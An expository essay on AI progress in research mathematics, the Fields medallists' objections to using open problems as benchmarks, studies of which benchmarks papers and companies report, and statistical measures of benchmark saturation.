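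In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score, 24.83%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a research system that solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4 in May 2026. Epoch AI had thought AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Epoch AI entered the problems itself and the developers never saw them, so access to the problems cannot explain the result. But the system had no limit on how often it could call its models, so its score is hard to compare with earlier ones. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

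### From known answers to open problems

When models can solve almost everything the problem writers can, the obvious next step is to use problems the writers cannot solve. Epoch AI now has a separate benchmark of unsolved research questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, invites people to set their AI agents to work on them, and keeps a public leaderboard of contributors.

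An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak, but it also has none to mark attempts against. Left to Solve therefore relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, and a program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. People still have to check that the Lean version of a problem means the same as the original. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if someone forgot to exclude it, an agent could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept the argument. Left to Solve had put 1,939 of its problems into Lean.

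An open problem also works only once as a test. After one model's solution is public, the next model may copy it. Two companies can still compare how many problems their models have solved, but the result depends heavily on which problems they tried.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training an internal model that soon solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

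Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analysed the release in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. The company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, probably for an easier selection of problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

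One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing sliver of other positions. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ when x is 10¹⁶. The Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so an expert can easily compare it with the original problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself, which lowers the error bound to roughly x^(1/2), or 10⁸.

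Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and in November the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers with proof code at about 45%. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs, which is common in research mathematics.

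### Counting the solved problems

A company's own list of successes cannot show how much of mathematics AI has changed, because the company chose the problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) starts from the open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

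The analysis also tests the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372.

Counting mentions leaves the choice of problems to mathematicians, but a problem can be mentioned often without being especially important. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis to prove other results, and each one adds to its count. Problems in large fields also tend to get more mentions because those fields produce more papers. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tries to rank importance directly by having language models compare problems in pairs, so AI models help decide which AI achievements matter most. OpenAI's release included solutions to 90 of the 500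 problems on the list.

### The Fields Medal winners' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems and help people study mathematics. But they objected to AI companies' "push" to solve such problems "as a benchmark", which they called detrimental to the science and its community.

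They argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem almost always had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea for years, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that understanding had grown. If a model can produce a solution that no person understands, solutions become a less reliable sign, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

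The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without properly explaining their methods or citing the people whose work they used. They fear that mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas will die out unless mathematicians are willing to develop and teach them. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

OpenAI's release includes a proof that settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent much of her career on the conjecture. The proof has a Lean certificate, but she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help, and many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. Mathematicians received the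 proof before any of them understood it, but understanding may come later, since Moshkovitz also expected to learn a lot from it.

### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, too many for one person to fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they do not fully understand. If some celebrated problems prove easy for a computer, he considers that a discovery rather than a loss. His comparison with existing practice is limited because someone who relies on such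 a theorem can usually ask a person who knows the proof, whereas at first nobody may know an AI system's proof well enough to explain it.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it released results. After the declaration, it approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent, unpaid group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release and promises better citations and explanations in future. These changes address the complaint about haste more directly than the objection to using open problems as a test.

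Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He places himself among the many whom the declaration seems to call wrong. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to models but has never paid him. He corrects the declaration's account of what mathematicians want, but his point is not very reassuring, because people who care most about solving problems have the most to lose when a computer solves them first.

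M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appeared with Nguyen's, was dissatisfied for almost the opposite reason. He fully agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He finds it odd to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand changes in their own institutions. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, likewise notes that mathematicians themselves chose the seven Millennium Prize problems, including Navier–Stokes, and offered $1 million for each.

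The argument became sharper after the October release. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone, "even a hated corporation", may solve mathematical problems, and that no one could enforce a ban once similar models are widely available. He saw no argument that abstaining would benefit the public and not just mathematicians' careers, but he also wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

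The two sides also describe AGMAI's advice differently. Aaronson writes that OpenAI published the results on the group's recommendation, while the association accuses the company of ignoring the group's main request. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) partly supports both accounts. In it, AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. It then draws on more than 600 survey replies to explain how companies should release any significant results they do produce. OpenAI could follow the advice on releases without accepting the request to stop.

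### Who chooses the problems and who gets the credit

The ImageNet contest changed computer vision, and researchers in that field entered it and could win. Mathematicians pose open problems to guide their own research or train their students, but an AI company decides which ones to attempt and when to publish. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that the AI industry regards theorem proving as a step towards more general reasoning. A correct proof gives a company with that aim useful evidence even if no mathematician reads it.

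This gives exact questions an advantage. Left to Solve includes the conjectures that its makers "could pin down exactly", because Lean cannot check anything vaguer. Mathematicians also look for better definitions, or a simpler reason why a known theorem is true, and those tasks have no agreed endpoint. If funding and attention follow the leaderboard, mathematics could narrow toward the kind of monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe in AI. The results so far reflect what companies prefer to test and are not evidence that mathematicians have changed what they study.

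Credit has already caused disputes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Roman Sauer was pleasantly surprised by how OpenAI's model used his work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite technique that replaces one geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in another paper. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", as the model used a method he and his colleagues had developed to make connections he had not made.

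A citation gives Sauer some credit, but it does not settle who authored the new proof. AGMAI describes the traditional rule that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. A model cannot take responsibility in that way, and a person who typed the prompt may not understand the proof. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people.

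Explaining AI proofs has no obvious reward. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, and someone has to find its main ideas, connect them to earlier research and make them teachable. A department that mainly counts new theorems will give that person little credit, since the theorem already exists. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss such problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that hiring and review recognise more kinds of work, including exposition, shared databases and reusable libraries of Lean proofs. It warns that these changes may temporarily give faculty more work.

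### Predicted effects

The most serious predictions concern the supply of problems and people. Three days before the declaration, Tao (2026) warned that good open problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything. He compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea.

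It is too early to know whether this will happen. A solution can also lead to new questions, and the zeta function result had at least one follow-up paper within days. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it, although the same model wrote those. A better test would be whether mathematicians are using the ideas in these proofs several years from now to pose problems they find worthwhile.

Whether a problem is open may matter less for students. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and got 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which all differ by 6. He found that the same process, applied to nth powers, always ends in the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He never proved the theorem, but he later understood the subject much better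 because he had tried. He learned from the attempt because he did not know that Euler had solved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A student today could learn from a solved problem in the same way, but would have to resist asking a model for the answer. Doctoral students have a further difficulty, because a thesis normally has to contain something new.

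## Which benchmarks researchers and companies choose to report

OpenAI chose which open mathematics problems its model would attempt and which results to publish. Researchers and companies make a similar choice when they report scores, because thousands of tests exist and a paper or announcement has room for only some of them. Two studies have counted these choices, and their results seem to conflict. Research papers from 2015 to 2020 relied heavily on a few datasets for each task, whereas most of the benchmarks in company announcements from 2025 were reported by only one company.

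### How concentrated research papers were

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied the records of Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. Anyone could add a result, and software run by Facebook's AI researchers searched new papers for further uses of each dataset. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. They treated the papers on each task as the work of one community.

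They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community has n datasets, and its papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. Because G is too low when there are few datasets, Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1). The corrected G is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

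Suppose bird recognition researchers use four datasets, one of them 70 times and the other three 10 times each. The popular dataset differs from each of the others by 60, and the others do not differ from one another, so the top line is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360. The bottom line is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800. G is therefore 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60. The median for the real communities in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each community's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, though the size and even the direction of that field's trend depended on the details of the statistical model.

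The coefficient can rise even if nobody abandons a dataset. Suppose papers use each of the four bird datasets 25 times, which gives a Gini of 0. Other teams then release six new datasets, each used by only one paper. The corrected coefficient rises to 0.60, although the four old datasets are as popular as before. This probably explains part of the real increase, because Koch and colleagues found that communities kept producing new datasets that few people used.

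### Borrowed datasets and the institutions behind them

Koch and colleagues also compared the datasets each community made with the ones it used. The table gives the median for each group of communities.

| Communities | Uses that involved a dataset made for another task | Datasets in use that were made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
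| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Outside language research, the typical research community made more than half of its datasets itself but mostly used datasets made by other communities. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested programs on data designed for generating images. Many used ImageNet, which Deng and Li's team had built for recognising objects.

Borrowing is not always a mistake. Some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to suit their task, while others use it unchanged, and the website's records do not separate the two. Researchers also borrow because a good dataset can cost millions of dollars. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch suggested that a researcher may also choose a famous dataset over one they know is more suitable, so that readers take the paper seriously. This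 resembles the peer-washing that Orr and Kang describe, in which citations make a dataset look reliable.

Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its last-named author and found that 12 mostly Western institutions, out of about 400, accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Most of the leading institutions ranked high because of one or two very popular datasets, not because they produced many.

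Koch thinks this gives elite institutions a subtle influence over which questions researchers ask. That might matter in face recognition, for example, where companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets. Those four made up about a third of all uses. The makers of one, MS-Celeb-1M, later withdrew it after a dispute over privacy. But the paper does not test whether funders' interests changed what researchers studied, and Koch told AIhub that it measured the risks of concentration without checking whether the harms had occurred.

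### Who sets the records

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) examined about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks from Papers with Code. They grouped researchers and institutions by their links to one another, including links beyond joint authorship. Groups were more likely to improve on the state of the art if they combined universities with companies, included several institutions and kept returning to the same benchmark.

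According to *AI research* (2021), a summary by the European Commission's AI Watch, groups that included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were also more likely to set a record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* reports that the universities in the leading groups were mainly American or Asian.

These results do not show that working with a company improves a university's research, because companies may choose the universities that are already strongest, and they also bring computing power. The finding about persistence may partly reflect the number of submissions. If every submission had an independent 5% chance of setting a record, a group that submitted ten times would have about a 40% chance of setting at least one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn against extending their results beyond the popular benchmarks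 they selected.

Nobody can now repeat either study with current data from the same source. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed Papers with Code on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it. The web address began redirecting to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the regularly updated score tables disappeared. The old data are still public, according to Coursera. In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee opened a new version at a slightly different address. A week later, Niels Rogge reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) that it had about 3,000 results. Its leaderboards can show more than one measure; the speech recognition table, for example, lists speed beside word error rate.

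### What companies put in their announcements

By then, many people were learning about new records from company blogs instead of papers. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Announcements for 112 of the models gave at least one benchmark score, and together they named 231 benchmarks.

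Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Readers comparing two companies' models will therefore find few scores that both published. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, that year's exam from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the exam can hardly separate models of similar strength.

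Some developers release far more models than others, so a plain count would favour their preferred tests. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked popularity by

√(number of developers × number of releases).

One measure of how widely a benchmark is reported gives a score of 6 to a test that one company reports in 36 releases, and 12 to a test that nine companies report in 16 releases. The highest-scoring tests were AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test). GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western companies and eighth among Chinese ones.

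Companies' choices were scattered partly because many of the benchmarks were new. More than a quarter of the 231 benchmarks came out in 2025, and a test published in November had little chance to appear in a second company's announcement that year. Many of these tests may have appeared in more companies' announcements in 2026. One year of data is also not enough to tell whether companies' choices were more or less scattered than before.

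Companies increasingly write the benchmarks as well. Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. These are shares of individual authors, so one benchmark with hundreds of authors can outweigh many with only a few. Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, 19 of them from 2025. OpenAI reported scores on ten of its own benchmarks.

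A company that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model. It may also have a good reason to write one, for example when no existing test covers a new ability. One rough check is whether rivals use the test, because they have no reason to adopt one built to make another company look good. Rivals adopted OpenAI's corrected version of SWE-bench, which was the seventh most popular benchmark of 2025.

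### One test under several names

Developers often disagreed about what a test measured. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI listed it under coding in one release and under "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. Alibaba's labels for it included "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all of the benchmarks.

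A benchmark's label can be accurate even if it differs from the one its makers use. Writing a program requires reasoning, for example, and a cheap model with a good coding score is cost-efficient. But a reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" results may be comparing a programming test with a chemistry test. The labels are direct evidence that people present the same kind of score as a sign of different abilities, though not that readers drew different conclusions.

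GPQA Diamond has moved further from its original purpose, which was to help researchers study how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Its questions were meant to be so hard that non-experts could not check the answers even with a search engine. Companies now report the score as a measure of general knowledge or reasoning, although 47% of the questions are about chemistry, 43% about physics and 10% about biology. This is a form of drift, because the use of the questions has changed while the questions have stayed the same.

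Companies kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, after it was criticised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report. However, the test was only released in January, so its use might have grown even faster without the criticism.

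Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements mainly to tell a story of progress, and only secondarily for practical comparison. The changing labels support this conclusion. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or harm, which also supports it, but more weakly, because companies usually put safety results in separate technical documents that the study left out.

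### Concentrated or scattered?

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A Gini coefficient can be high even when most benchmarks appear only once, as in the example with six new bird datasets. Baack and colleagues' published counts imply a coefficient of at least 0.5 for the 231 benchmarks, not far below the 0.60 for the typical research community. In both studies, a few benchmarks were popular and many were hardly used, but Koch and colleagues emphasised the popular ones while Baack and colleagues emphasised the rest.

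The studies also counted different things. Koch and colleagues excluded every dataset that only its creators had used, which removed many of the rarest ones, while Baack and colleagues kept them. A use in Papers with Code could mean that researchers had trained a program on the dataset, whereas a mention in an announcement is nearly always a test result. A paper on sentiment analysis needs only one or two sentiment datasets, but the announcement of a general-purpose model has to cover mathematics, programming, pictures and much else.

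But this variety does not explain all the scattering. About 50 of the 231 benchmarks test mathematics and 25 test coding, so companies had many tests to choose from even for a single ability. The years also differ, because before 2020 most researchers could train a program on one task's data and compare it directly with earlier programs, which made a familiar dataset especially useful.

A third collection suggests that papers and companies use largely separate sets of tests. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a study of whether benchmarks reflect the difficulties of working in an organisation, gathered 321 benchmarks from leading conference papers, 166 from the technical documents that AI laboratories publish with their models, and 106 from industry indices. Only 13 of the 321 conference benchmarks also appeared in another group, and three of those appeared in all three groups. The benchmarks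 from the laboratories and the indices overlapped much more with each other. A student who builds a test for a conference therefore has little reason to expect a large company to report it.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because laboratories run tests with different software, which may phrase a question or mark an answer differently. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen such programs and reports that scores on nominally the same test can differ by up to 20 percentage points. IBM describes a shared database that has converted more than 22,000 results on 2,200 benchmarks from 31 formats into one. This makes it easier to see how someone produced a score, but the database cannot include scores that companies never published.

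### How researchers use rankings they distrust

Counts of papers and announcements cannot show why anyone chose a test. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they chose language models and what they thought of leaderboards. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on computer systems or privacy, and one in another field. Five were doctoral students, two were postdocs and one was a master's student.

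Five of the eight had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards beforehand. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one language researcher estimated that 90% of choices were made this way. Several waited for others to try a new model first. Once they had a good enough model, they tended to keep it for later projects.

The paradox in the title is that people distrust rankings but use them anyway. Seven participants knew that companies can tune models to a fixed test, and one brought up Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena. Yet some still used a ranking to cut a long list of models to a few to try. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a ranking that cannot separate first place from third may still show that the fortieth model is not worth trying. Similarly, SuperGLUE's average separated strong models from weak ones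 better than it identified the best.

Sadeghi and colleagues say that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them, while a chart in the same paper puts the number at six. Even six is hard to reconcile with the number of participants who had barely heard of leaderboards. One researcher in human–computer interaction said they had never checked a ranking. It is safer to conclude that participants who knew the rankings used them cautiously, and that the others formed an opinion when the interviewer showed them examples. The same doubt applies to the finding that all participants preferred rankings based on votes to fixed tests.

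The fields differed most in what it takes to publish. All three language researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models, which one called "a tradition". The researchers in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy did not feel this pressure. Reviewers in human–computer interaction accept studies of models that are no longer new, and privacy researchers get credit for proving mathematically that a method protects data. The study included one to three people per field, all recruited through a single Canadian university and its contacts, so it can show that these differences exist but not how common they are.

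### Do reviewers' demands narrow research?

In a 2022 essay, Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni argue that pursuing record scores, which they call SOTA-chasing, crowds out more promising work, such as collaboration with other disciplines, and encourages exaggerated claims that could lead to another AI winter. They blame poor reviewing and a lack of leadership. A reviewer with ten papers to read in a few evenings can check in seconds whether a number is the highest in a table, but needs hours to judge an unfamiliar idea. This strengthens the incentive Koch and Peterson describe to make small, safe improvements.

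Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Hooker's 1995 warning that treating research as a competition leads to a race for marginal gains at the expense of more substantial progress. Dehghani and colleagues describe how this pressure also affects the choice of tests. In their account, the wider research community strongly influences which tasks an author includes, so a method's apparent success depends partly on what others already consider worth measuring.

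A requirement to beat or match the best system can exclude researchers for lack of money, even if their method would work equally well on a large model. One of Sadeghi and colleagues' participants said that reviewers had asked why a study did not use a larger model, when the university could not afford to run one.

Defenders of shared scores reply that benchmarks also help outsiders, because anyone can use the data once a wealthy institution has paid to collect and label them. Despite his worries about concentration, Koch told AIhub that a score makes a paper's contribution clear to people who couldn't evaluate it in detail. For some tasks, he said, perhaps five graduate students in the world could read the paper, study its code and make that evaluation. An unknown author who sets a record also doesn't need a famous supervisor to vouch for the result, as they did when reviewers in computational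 linguistics gave high marks to their own school.

How well this reply works depends on which resource is scarce. For the Netflix Prize it was data, and once Netflix released its ratings, Joseph Sill could compete from home. For recent language models it is computing power, which a free test set does not provide. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' finding that groups with large companies set more records suggests that this barrier already mattered before 2021. Shared tests still help a small laboratory show that it has matched a larger rival at lower cost, but only if reviewers give credit for that.

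### Cause or accompaniment?

None of these studies establishes how much leaderboards change what people work on. Researchers may choose the same dataset because it has a leaderboard, but also because it is free, well made or the only one large enough. They also need some shared data to compare results. Those other reasons would produce a high Gini coefficient even without pressure to top a leaderboard.

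Comparing the studies suggests that pressure for high scores and reliance on a few datasets can occur separately. Only the language researchers told Sadeghi and colleagues that reviewers demanded comparisons with the best models. If this demand were the main cause of concentration, language research should have been unusually concentrated and borrowed heavily from famous datasets. Koch and colleagues found that it borrowed least and that its concentration grew more slowly than elsewhere. This does not rule out the demand as the main cause, because the interviews took place years after the period that the papers cover and the field has changed enormously.

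The interviews contain the most direct evidence of influence, because the language researchers named reviewers' expectations as a reason for choosing which models to compare their work with. This does not by itself show that leaderboards decided their research topics. In one case, a leaderboard did affect the choice of topic. The researcher looked for areas where the top models did badly and worked there instead of competing on tests that were nearly solved.

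It is unclear whether benchmarks influence what companies build or whether companies choose benchmarks that suit their existing models and plans. A developer can run 100 tests and announce the 15 with the best results, in which case the benchmarks influenced the advertisement but not the model. Or it can decide to build agents, and then write or look for tests that show them off. All 12 of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classed as strategic planning, a skill agents need, came out in 2025. They may have led companies to work on agents, or companies may have wanted them because they were already working on agents. Announcements alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but internal records of training decisions could, as could statements like OpenAI's that it wanted to track dangerous abilities with SWE-bench.

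The end of Papers with Code offers a better test of whether leaderboards drive academic researchers' choice of datasets. In July 2025 Meta removed the site's live rankings for many tasks at once, and events in any one task are unlikely to have prompted the decision. Some datasets were also ranked elsewhere, while others were not. If leaderboards do drive researchers' choices, the datasets that lost their only public ranking should since have lost users faster than similar datasets that kept one.

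## How benchmarks saturate and what is done to prolong their use

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* was the first large study of how benchmarks age. Researchers at the Medical University of Vienna used data from Papers with Code, which has since closed, on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They plotted the record score over time for the 654 benchmarks with long enough histories. Some benchmarks have several metrics, so this gave 1,079 curves, which a program sorted by shape. 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a late jump.

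A curve may flatten because scores have almost reached the test's ceiling, which is called saturation. It may also flatten because methods have stopped improving for a while or because researchers have lost interest in the test. The 241 late jumps show that a test can become informative again after a long flat stretch.

### An index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation from a leaderboard's scores at a single point in time. They began with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring, recent results and mentions in at least five reports, then added some from other sources to fill gaps. The final sample of 60 ranges from GLUE and MMLU to FrontierMath. A team of 23 researchers recorded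 each test's age, size, format and known faults.

The index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance might produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions, then

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α ),

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and

index = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is 1 if the two models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". The exponent α controls how much the number of questions matters, and they set it to 0.5.

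Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 87%. With α at 0.5, the formula treats the 1,000 questions as only about 32. The standard error is then about eight percentage points, R is 0.37 and the index is 0.87. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

### Are half of benchmarks saturated?

The figure of 29 depends heavily on α. The same two scores on the same 1,000 questions can give almost any result:

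| α | Questions the formula counts | Standard error of the gap | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 points | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 points | 0.87 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.01 | Low |

The last row uses the ordinary standard error for 1,000 independent questions, which makes a three-point gap about 2.1 standard errors. Most researchers would accept that as a real difference, but the test still counts as highly saturated under the default setting.

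Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions (an exponent of 0.5) because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the full counts would make the largest tests look hardly saturated. Allowing for extra noise is also sensible, since the ordinary formula ignores faulty questions and differences in testing software, but the square root does not estimate that noise.

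Using the full count (α = 1) causes the opposite problem. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, leaving almost no room for improvement. The default index is 0.92, but with the full count it would be about 0.14, or "low".

When Akhtar and colleagues varied their settings, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the results at α = 0.5 and α = 1. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The study is therefore good evidence that Math-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, which had an index of 0.22, but weak evidence that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

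The index also ignores the highest achievable score, measuring only how close the top scores are to each other. By the paper's definition, a test is saturated only if its top scores are both close together and near that maximum. If they are only close together, the test is stagnant. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, had an index of 0.99 when the top models scored about 79%, which looks more like stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore become useful again when a better kind of model appears.

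### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Belief | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No detectable difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
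| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Several groups | Tests by experts did better than others of similar age; synthetic ones were too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than those with free answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests are more saturated | All 60 | A modest rise with age, not statistically significant; no clear effect of popularity once age was considered |
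| Tests built from templates saturate faster than varied ones | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

The paper's conclusion emphasises the first result, that private test data gave no visible protection against saturation. But the study included only four private benchmarks, so it could hardly have detected any. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual one in 20 threshold for statistical significance, because it would happen by chance one time in 16 if private benchmarks saturated half the time, as public ones roughly did.

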